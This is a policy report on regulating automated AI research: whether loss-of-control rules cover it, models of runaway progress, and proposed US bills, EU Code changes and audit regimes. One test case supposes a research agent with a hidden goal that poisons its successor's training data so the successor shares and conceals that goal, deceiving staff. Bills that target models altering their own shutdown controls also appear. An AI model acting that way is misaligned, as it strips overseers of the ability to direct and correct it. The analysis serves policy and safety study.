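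## Does "loss of control" cover the risks of automated AI research?

Loss of control covers the danger that research agents will corrupt the models they help to build. It doesn't cover the risks of AI research speeding up while people stay in control of every model, and neither do the other domains that the EU Code and the state laws require. The case for a separate domain for automated AI research depends largely on how much faster the research becomes.

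### The case for a single category

Research ability is a means to more capable models rather than a harm in itself, and other things also bring dangerous models closer. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, attributes AI progress to more computing power and better software. A company that buys twice as many chips therefore also speeds up the arrival of dangerous models, but neither the EU Code nor the state laws treat chip purchases as a risk domain.

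The worst outcome of automated research is arguably a system that nobody can control. Anthropic warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control over AI systems. As long as people keep control, they can slow a project down, repair a flawed model or switch it off, so control may help against all the other dangers. Assessing research ability as part of loss-of-control risk also keeps related evidence together. A strong research model that accepts correction may be less worrying than a weaker one that hides its work, and a company could miss this if one team scored research skill and another scored disobedience.

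The weapons and cyber domains then act as a backstop, since any dangerous successor model gets its own assessment. Those assessments also catch dangerous models that people designed without AI's help. Testing a model's knowledge of virology is also much easier than working out how much AI has sped up a company's research.

### The case for a separate domain

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automation raises risk. People understand and control less of the research, and they have less time to deal with what it produces. "Loss of control" refers to the first, but a shortage of time can hurt people even if every model does exactly what its developer wants.

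*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also treats loss of control as only part of the problem. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the paper describes three classes of risk: capabilities that grow faster than society can adapt, lost oversight of automated research, and concentrated power. IFP's list is similar. The distinction between loss of control and the other risks makes sense regardless of who draws it, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the field is small and its members build on one another's work (Eth and Davidson are among the 22).

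Rapid change can do harm even if AI models obey their operators. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that adjusting to a new technology may cost more the faster the change happens. They compare this to the "China Shock", in which competition from Chinese imports displaced some manufacturing workers faster than they could find other jobs. Regulators, courts and legislatures could also fail to keep up, and a political elite might use a temporary advantage to capture them.

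The backstop may also work too late. Suppose a company tests for cyber skills every January and July. If research becomes four times as fast, two years of progress at the old pace would happen in the six months between tests, and a model that was well below the threshold in January could be far above it in July. IFP considers a more extreme scenario, in which jumps as large as Claude Mythos's jump in cyber capabilities happen every week or even every day.

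Testing more often, as a supporter of a single category could propose, would help if the tests were quick and automatic. But someone would still have to design new tests as models outgrow the old ones and build safeguards once a model fails, and that work doesn't automatically speed up along with the research.

### Four test cases

The table shows how the required domains apply to four situations.

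| Situation | Loss of control | Another required domain |
|---|---|---|
| An obedient model doubles research speed | No | No, unless it or a later model is dangerous in another way |
| A research agent plants a flaw in its successor | Yes | Perhaps, depending on what the flaw does |
| A rival uses a stolen research system | Not while the rival controls it | No, though security duties apply to the theft |
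| One company or government gains a decisive lead | No | Only for particular uses, such as cyberattacks |

#### An obedient model that doubles research speed

The harm here is lost preparation time. If, for example, hospitals need 18 months to protect their equipment against a new kind of AI-driven attack, and models able to carry it out are 24 months away, the hospitals have six months to spare. If research doubles in speed, the models arrive after 12 months, six months before the hospitals are ready.

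In this example, the cyber threshold could work perfectly, and the company would find its new model dangerous and hold it back until its safeguards were ready. If every capable developer did the same, the hospitals might be safe, and a separate domain would add little. But the threshold binds only developers the rules cover. If another developer reached the same ability a few months later and released its model without safeguards, the hospitals would still need the time they had lost.

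Loss of control doesn't apply, because staff can correct and shut down every model involved. Lost time is not one of the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess.

#### A flaw in the successor

Suppose a research agent has acquired an unintended goal. While preparing training data for the next model, it adds examples that will make that model share the goal and conceal it. Staff then wrongly believe that they can direct the new model. This is loss of control under the EU Code's definition, which doesn't depend on how people lost control. The state laws' clause on "evading" a developer's control probably covers it too, if the potential harm is large enough.

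The agent could also introduce the flaw by mistake. The EU definition still applies if the mistake makes the successor unreliable, but "evading" poorly describes an agent that was trying to do its job. An attacker who has compromised the agent could also make the successor secretly obey them. The successor would then still be under human control, but the control would be the attacker's, so the case would look more like theft.

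The flaw is harder to find than to classify. Toner and colleagues note that researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce. A company that only checks whether its current model resists shutdown could find no problem and still be training a compromised successor. This gap is a good reason to improve the tests for loss of control, but moving the risk to a separate domain wouldn't reveal the flaw any sooner.

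#### A stolen research system

If a rival steals a research model and runs it on the rival's own chips, the developer can no longer shut down that copy. This is arguably a loss of control, although the rival can still direct the copy and switch it off. The model also hasn't evaded anyone, because a person took it.

Both the EU Code and California's law impose security duties that cover model theft. But how much security a company thinks it needs depends on what it believes a thief could do with the model. Google recommends stronger protection for models that can automate research. A company that assesses only weapons, hacking and loss of control might not consider the years of research a thief could save by using the model.

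In practice this gap may be small. A model that is excellent at AI research is probably also an excellent programmer, and may well be good enough at hacking to need strong protection anyway. A thief would also need computing power to benefit from the system, and more chips can run more copies or run them faster. A rival with large data centres could gain far more from a stolen research system than a criminal gang.

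#### A decisive lead

Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small difference in technical skill between developers could create a large gap in capabilities and power. InfoCom reports that Chan, Winter and colleagues also worry that the mere prospect of one side gaining a decisive advantage could provoke an international conflict.

If a leading company used its models for cyberattacks or mass persuasion, the EU Code's domains for cyber offence and harmful manipulation would cover those uses, but not the company's lead itself. The Code lists concentration of power only as one of the examples that signatories must consider, and the state laws don't mention it.

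A safety framework may not be the right place to deal with this risk. The company would have to assess its own success as a danger, and it could get just as far ahead by buying more chips. But the company has evidence that governments lack. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. By then, competition authorities and foreign ministries would have little time to act.

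### How could research run away?

Faster research makes three of these cases worse: the lost preparation time, the theft and the decisive lead. In 2025, Forethought modeled whether research could keep getting faster once AI systems did all of it, even if the AI company bought no more chips.

In the model, better software lets the same chips do more research, for example by running more AI researchers at once. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

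| Doubling | AI researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months | Runaway: papers needed | Runaway: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the fizzle case, the work needed triples with each doubling of the workforce, so progress slows. In the runaway case, the work needed grows by only half with each doubling, so progress speeds up. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, and their total length approaches eight months. Under the model, progress would become infinite by that point, but physical limits would stop it earlier, though nobody knows how much earlier.

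Forethought expresses the balance between the two forces as a number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The condition for runaway progress is that *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, the length stays the same and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer.

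The right value of *r* is hard to know. For image recognition, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess, the central estimate is 0.8, which would mean that progress would fizzle out. Forethought's best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4, but it lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because researchers made past improvements while their computing power for experiments was growing.

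That range allows very different speeds of progress. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 2, the next four doublings take less than eight weeks in total. If *r* is 0.5, they take about two and a half years. The software ends up sixteen times better than after the first doubling in both cases, but a three-month review would be useless in the first case and manageable in the second.

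Software could improve quickly at first even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. Forethought calculates that with an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in slightly less than a year before slowing down substantially, so reviewers could fall behind during that time.

Training time is another obstacle, since a research system can't improve very quickly if each new version takes months to train. Forethought argues that better software also reduces the compute needed for training. If efficiency improves by a factor of 30, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. Training time might then delay runaway improvement rather than prevent it, provided that large efficiency gains continue.

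Chan, Winter and colleagues are more confident that *r* is above 1. According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, they cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If companies fully automate the research and such returns continue, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of their paper, calls the evidence for this kind of acceleration preliminary.

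### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, so it wouldn't keep getting faster if companies added no more staff or chips. But they think the feedback is getting stronger.

Their calculation covers one cycle of the loop. They assume that research effort has to double for software efficiency to double again (an *r* of 1). Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

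To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI didn't help engineers much at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, based on Anthropic's staff survey. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, AI would have had to make staff about nine times as productive.

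The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's productivity, while research also depends on chips. Both points suggest that the true gain is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point than older ones did. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

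The result is also sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 1.9, the top of the range that 董 reports, the condition would fall from 15% to about 8% per point, and even the rough estimate of 9% would exceed it. But historical estimates like Forethought's count researchers and leave out the growth in computing power, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. The finding that feedback isn't yet strong enough is plausible, but the margin is small given how uncertain the inputs are.

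This finding doesn't contradict Forethought's model, which starts when AI can do all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure a stage when people still do much of it. The loop could be too weak now but strong enough later, or AI could automate all of the research and still hit a limit on chips or data.

Progress might also accelerate only in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term, in areas such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Virology might improve much more slowly. If so, risks in the cyber domain would rise well before those in the biological weapons domain. Some gains would also reach a limit quickly. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency, however capable the research agent is.

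Early tests of agents working alone have shown modest results. The Decoder describes an experiment in which METR gave six AI models a public challenge to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times as fast through 82 separate improvements. The AI agents started from a highly optimised version and had budgets of up to $10,000, but made only small contributions. This is consistent with diminishing returns, but improvements are also particularly hard to find in a project that people have already optimised so heavily.

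Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the economics paper, caution in a note published by METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Experts still disagree widely, as they did at the CSET workshop. A model's trouble with operating a mouse and keyboard looked to some participants like a sign of limited intelligence, and to others like a software problem that would soon disappear.

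Forecasts differ just as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the median expert gave a threefold acceleration in effective computing power by 2029 a 20% chance, while the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave it 8%. By contrast, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update in which the AI Futures Project says, in the title, that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

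### What if the acceleration is modest?

A 20% speed-up in AI research would call for very different rules than a 1,000% speed-up. Suppose a company reviews its models every six months and competes with a rival that started at the same level but doesn't use AI for research.

| Research speed | Progress between reviews, at the old pace | Lead over the rival after two years, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
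| 1.2 times | About 7 months | About 5 months |
| 2 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 18 years |

At 1.2 times the old speed, the case for a separate domain is weak. Reviewers could handle the extra month of progress by testing slightly more often. A five-month lead is valuable commercially but probably not decisive, and it would shrink if the rival automated its research too. A thief would gain less from stealing the system. The weapons and cyber thresholds would catch most dangerous models in time, or at least no later than they do now.

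Even if AI sped up research only modestly, the risk of a flawed successor would remain, because it depends on how much of the work people still understand, not on how fast it goes. A company short of chips could hand most of its research to AI, gain only 20% in speed, and still train a model that nobody could reliably direct. But loss of control already covers this case. If acceleration is modest, a broad reading of loss of control, with serious tests for sabotage and strong security, would deal with most of the danger.

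If AI progress runs at twice its old speed, the case is more evenly balanced. Six-monthly reviews still work if companies allow for a year's worth of progress between them, but hospitals, regulators and competitors have half as long to prepare. At ten times the old speed, a company could comply with every existing threshold and still change the world faster than anyone outside it could respond. A risk domain that covers only whether models obey would then leave out much of the danger.

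Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that AI already improves too fast for most people to follow, so the public and policymakers might miss even a dramatic acceleration in its early stages. This is a reason to treat automated AI research as a separate risk domain, even for someone who expects it to have modest effects. A company that has to assess only loss of control can correctly conclude that its models are obedient without having to find out how fast its research is going.

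## What would new rules on automated AI research require?

No existing law clearly requires a developer to report how much AI speeds up its research. Proposed changes range from including more questions in voluntary tests to banning self-improving models.

Some proposals respond to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the congressman's office. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than slowing down now. IFP points out that the letter gives no specific reason to think that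 full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, or that pacing is a good response. Many policies would satisfy the request.

### Monitoring through voluntary tests

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would add AI research to the tests that companies already agree to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for the tests. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the bill in August 2026. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists it as H.R. 10180, with the status "introduced".

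The bill deals with an AI system's ability "to autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system. Under the text in U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), NIST could agree to evaluate a frontier system before deployment only if:

- the evaluation tests the system for this ability;
- the developer agrees to tell NIST, on request, how far AI was involved in building the system.

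NIST could ask a company for figures it already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI did without human review, and how it made the estimate. NIST would use the answers to track trends across the industry.

The bill has no threshold and no penalty. Rep. Pat Harrigan's office stresses that it creates no new mandates and that companies can still decline to work with NIST. The bill restricts NIST, which "may not enter into" an agreement without these terms, and this could leave NIST with less information. If a company wanted its model tested for biological risks but refused to discuss its research, NIST would have to turn it away and would lose the biology results too.

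NIST's pre-deployment testing would not cover a model that a company keeps in-house. The company's answers to the questions could still provide some information about such a model if the company had used it to build one that NIST did test. But a company that keeps no figures could give only an estimate, and the bill seems to leave existing agreements unchanged.

OpenAI has also proposed that a federal centre measure self-improvement. If the centre applied one method to every company, their figures would be comparable, unlike Anthropic's index and OpenAI's self-defined milestones.

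### Mandatory reports

Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would make some disclosures compulsory. The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers of those models would have seven days to report a dangerous discovery, including evidence that a model can autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI. If the evidence showed that a model could improve itself, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

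The bill comes much closer to addressing automated AI research than anything in the state laws, because it makes the ability itself reportable even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers models that never leave the company. But the clause on this ability, quoted by IFP, applies to an internal model that has shown it can significantly speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". Research agents usually work at an engineer's request. If "unprompted" means that nobody requested the research, the clause would miss a company whose staff gave their agents one project after another. If it means only that nobody guided the model through the steps, the clause could cover much of what leading companies already do.

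Gradual change is also hard to see in a single report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that developers report on their automated research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. This would apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The proposal is based on US securities law, which requires public companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events within days.

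In their filings, developers would mainly report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. They could supplement these with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time AI replaced. They would also have to report what share of the AI's output a person examined.

Together, these figures could show a regulator that oversight has declined, even if the company doesn't know how much faster its research is going. Suppose a company's agents produce twice as many results as in the previous quarter, while the share that staff examine falls from 10% to 2%. For every 100 results the agents produced before, they now produce 200, and staff examine 4 of them instead of 10, a drop of 60%.

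Each filing would also include an assessment of human review against a legal test of meaningful oversight. The criteria are whether people can and do intervene before AI output enters the wider research process, whether the volume and speed of the output leave them able to check it, whether they have enough information to check it, and whether the review rules keep them in control of the AI's decisions.

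A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. For example, a developer that admitted nobody checks its agents' work would not be punished for the admission. The regulator could still use the filing to investigate whether the developer was breaking its own framework, and to set stricter standards in the next cycle.

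### Thresholds with consequences

The same blueprint would make automated AI research one of five risk domains that every framework has to cover, separate from loss of control. A developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, set thresholds, and say what it will do when a model reaches them. The government would set minimum standards for all of this. The domain would be written into the statute, so no regulator could drop it. This would fill the gap in the EU Code and the state laws fairly directly.

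The thresholds would have to describe model behaviour or test results. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, would therefore need rewording, as it would if it were to serve as a tier under the EU Code. Frameworks would also have to state when development or deployment stops. If there were a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would be expected to halt until it was settled.

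Senior officials could order a developer to stop immediately if a danger arose that the standards didn't cover. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Fast research seems unlikely to meet that test without evidence of what the resulting models could do.

IFP suggests instead that policy encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. Someone would first specify which kinds of research qualify and set thresholds for them, and the policy would apply once a company passed a threshold. The staff and computing power could go towards serving customers and developing new applications, or towards making models safer and society more resilient.

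For example, a company with 100,000 chips on high-risk research might move 40,000 to running models for customers and 20,000 to safety work. The remaining 40,000 would still improve its models, perhaps faster than all 100,000 could have a few years earlier. IFP accepts that a "paced" version of automated research might still bring much faster progress than today's.

The plan would waste less than a ban, because the chips and researchers would stay in use. But IFP leaves the thresholds for later and doesn't say how strong the incentives would be. Elsewhere in its plan, it suggests that CAISI subsidise computing power for companies' safety teams, which could serve as one incentive. A company that expected a decisive lead from its research would probably need a much larger one. It could also call a project safety research when the main result was a more capable model, since work on making agents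 reliable often improves both safety and capability.

### Bans

In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would license model training and deployment, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

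How much the ban would prohibit depends on what counts as self-improvement. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna describes it as AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", and says that nobody can build this yet. A ban based on that description would not affect current research at Anthropic and OpenAI. It would prohibit something close to what Clark calls the "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement, but allow the "prosaic" version, in which AI makes the companies steadily more productive.

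Khanna also supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on it in September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place. Casar says it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

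The sponsors' documents define superintelligence differently. Their press release defines it as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that only match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say that current models already meet the summary's definition. Because the penalties are so severe, the definition should be clear enough to rule out that argument.

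The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it targets | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI that autonomously helps with or conducts AI research | A voluntary testing agreement | Answer NIST's questions and take its test | NIST | No penalty |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Automated AI research as a risk domain | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year on training | Set thresholds, report quarterly and after material changes | Federal examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Penalties, and emergency orders for severe harm |
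| IFP | Research likely to pose severe risks | Thresholds still to be set | Shift resources to safer uses | Not settled, though CAISI would gain staff and access | Incentives, with no stated penalty |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves or change their own controls | Any such model | Stop until the agency approves | A new agency and auditors inside companies | Criminal penalties for some conduct |
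| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and AI that replaces people in developing AI | Immediate ban and pause | Stop | A new federal department | Prison or dissolution |

The bans have little chance while Republicans control Congress and the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants any guardrails to be voluntary, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Reporting rules have support from both parties. Whitesides and Moran, who sponsored the monitoring and incident bills, founded what they call the first congressional caucus on AI safety and innovation with Representative Don Beyer in November (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI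 Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint congressional committee to deal with automated AI research.

### Would a federal law displace the state laws?

A broad federal law on frontier AI could remove some of the states' powers without replacing them. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). States could still pass laws of general applicability and regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The act could block much of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require, because they single out frontier developers and largely cover what those developers do before release.

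In return, the draft would create a federal audit system. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would have to hire verification organisations licensed by CAISI. These would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, whereas Illinois's auditors can only judge whether the developer follows it.

An adequacy review would help with automated AI research only if the law counted such research as a risk. The verifiers would assess how well a company mitigates "catastrophic risks", which the draft defines in its first section. If Congress used California's definition, a verifier could reject a framework because it protected poorly against biological weapons, but not because it ignored the speed of research. CAISI would also monitor general AI progress, which could include automated research. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for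 CAISI until 2029.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is a separate bill drawn from this draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It would require audits and transparency reports. IFP lists three duties in the bill that affect internal models. Developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before using a model internally, send Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has similar duties but allows 15 days for most incidents. Sending the information to a federal department would solve the problem of it staying with a state emergency agency. But the summaries would still be about catastrophic risk, so a company might not have to mention that its research speed had doubled.

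If Congress enacted these duties together with the draft's ban on state laws, the biggest loss for oversight of automated AI research might be New York's power to make new reporting rules. The state laws set no threshold for this research, but without the ban, New York could start asking for figures on it from 2027.

Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could require more, and the whole federal regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

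### Who would check the companies?

Like Khanna's bill, IFP's proposal would put outsiders inside the laboratories. CAISI would send its own staff into the companies so that the government knows about major research projects and internal models. The September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues also discusses embedded auditors. Its authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the idea doesn't come only from the companies' critics.

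Embedded auditors suit this risk because most of the evidence is in work logs and staff conversations. An auditor who visits once a year might see only that a company had completed its quarterly assessments. An embedded auditor could notice that researchers had stopped reading their agents' code, or that a manager had redefined "leads" a week before the figures were due.

Working inside a company for years can also make an auditor sympathetic to it, and a company that pays its auditors can pressure them. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore start with government examiners, including a standing team like those the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. Private auditors would join only once enough good ones existed. Companies would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could depend too heavily on one client, and both public and private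 examiners would rotate.

The administration prefers a voluntary alternative. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It isn't legally enforceable. Trump told reporters the same day that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Common Dreams. They have some reason to, because a serious accident at one company could lead to regulation of them all. But if they are all speeding up research to keep pace with each other, none has much reason to tell another to slow down. The government's role may still grow. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a task force under Jay Clayton that was shaping its relationship with developers.

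### Is there a workable definition?

Gradient Flow, an AI newsletter, objected in November 2026 that regulators have no workable definition. The proposals partly support this objection. One test case is a company in the position Anthropic reported for August 2026, when Claude led 26% of its AI research under human supervision.

- Under the Monitoring Act, NIST could ask about all of it, since "facilitate" covers a great deal.
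- Under the blueprint for quarterly filings, the company would report the computing power its agents used and how much of their output people checked.
- Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the answer would depend on the meaning of "unprompted".
- Under Khanna's description of his ban, the company would be doing nothing wrong.
- Casar's phrase "instead of humans" could describe the work that Claude led, or only a future in which people do none of it.

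These differences matter less than they seem to, because the broadest definitions come with the mildest duties. A company that reports too much to NIST loses some staff time. The objection is much stronger against the bans, since an engineer who could go to prison needs to know in advance what is illegal.

A narrow ban could also be easy to evade. If it covered only AI that trains itself, a company could have an employee approve each training run and claim that a person was still in charge. The legal test of meaningful oversight in the proposed quarterly filings could help. A ban might apply only where people no longer have the time or information to check what the AI does, so a nominal approval wouldn't exempt the company. Courts would still have to decide how much checking is enough, but they often apply similar standards, such as whether a doctor took reasonable care.

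### Is it too early to set standards?

Dean Ball has warned that governments could set standards too early. A standard written for today's research agents could require the wrong safeguards for later ones, and companies would spend their time meeting it. For example, a regulator might decide in 2027 that people must examine 10% of all AI research output, and the regulator might learn by 2029 that automated monitors catch more problems.

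The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would partly avoid this by reviewing its standards on a fixed cycle, but its safety margins could never fall below those of the previous cycle. The regulator could drop the 10% rule only if satisfied that the monitors kept the public at least as safe. That condition is sensible when good evidence exists, but without such evidence an early mistake could last for years.

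The blueprint also gives a good reason not to wait. Human oversight declines as automation increases, so a regulator that starts late may find that nobody at the company can explain how the research works. Collecting figures early would create a baseline and help settle whether automation leads to runaway progress or a stall. The government could do this without choosing a threshold yet.

Given this uncertainty, IFP favours measures that would be worthwhile even if research never accelerated much, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It also wants to raise CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, with a staff of 184. IFP argues that doing nothing could also lead to bad policy, because a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. The same reasoning supports introducing mandatory reports before mandatory limits, but research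 could accelerate sharply while the government was still collecting reports.

### Would the rules leak secrets or help China?

Information about how a company automates its research is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Under the proposal for quarterly filings, the government would keep the filings confidential and publish only industry-wide reports and summaries about safety and oversight. But one agency would hold the figures of every leading American developer, making it an attractive target for spies.

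The damage from a leak would depend on what the filings contained. If China learned that agents used 60% of a company's research computing power, it would know automation was going well but not how to copy it. A description of a new training method would be far more useful. IFP thinks most leading companies in the US and China already understand the general technical trends, and that the public interest in each company's use of automated research outweighs commercial concerns. It would leave publication of those figures voluntary and keep certain breakthroughs secret. Regulators could similarly ask for agents' share of computing power, review rates and incidents rather than methods.

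The larger worry is that rules will slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the Great American AI Act draft, warned in FedScoop against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The strength of this objection depends on the rule. If American developers are nine months ahead and a ban stops their research for six months, their lead falls to three months, assuming Chinese developers keep up their pace. A quarterly report might take a few employees several weeks to write, which would hardly affect the lead.

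Khanna, who supports stronger limits, wants an enforceable treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and allows monitoring of frontier laboratories. He argues that the Chinese government has even more to fear from losing control of AI because it runs a more closed society. The United States and China agreed at a summit in September to begin a dialogue on AI risks, which is far less than the monitoring he wants.

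IFP recommends preparing for an agreement without counting on one. It calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen the American lead, more intelligence work on Chinese developers, and research into verifying what a data centre is doing. It also proposes building a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify. Verification matters because neither the United States nor China is likely to slow its research on trust, and an inspector would need to tell whether a data centre was training a model or only answering customers' questions. The tighter controls could also make China less willing to cooperate, if it saw the talks as a way to keep it behind.

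### What could change without a new statute?

CAISI could probably adopt much of the Monitoring Act today. Companies sign its testing agreements voluntarily, so it could ask for the same information in the next agreement it negotiates. Companies could refuse, but CAISI could still run its other tests, which the bill would not allow it to do after a refusal.

IFP also recommends that CAISI write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI capabilities. These would be voluntary, but if they became national standards and called for a threshold for automated AI research, large developers in California would have to address the threshold in their frameworks.

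New York's office could go further and use its rulemaking power to require developers to report certain measures in the proposed quarterly filings, such as the share of computing power that agents use and the share of the agents' output that people check.

In the EU, the AI Office could ask for similar figures through guidance. The Code already requires companies to describe how they use a model to develop other models. The AI Office could explain that it expects this description to include the share of research that the model leads and the rate of human review, and that a sentence about engineers using the model "widely" isn't enough. This would be quicker than guidance on risk tiers, since it would only clarify the contents of a report that companies already have to write.

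A revision of the Code could add a fifth specified risk, named after the harm of dangerous models arriving before safeguards are ready. Every signatory would then have to set measurable tiers for it. But companies would have to sign the revised Code, and a company that disliked the new risk could decline and try to show compliance with the AI Act another way.

California's Department of Technology has a narrower role, because its yearly recommendations can address only which models and developers the law covers. It could recommend lowering the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below the current threshold. The department could also recommend covering any model that can automate AI research, regardless of the compute used to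 train it. Either change would require legislation, and newly covered developers would still have to assess only the catastrophic risks the law already lists.
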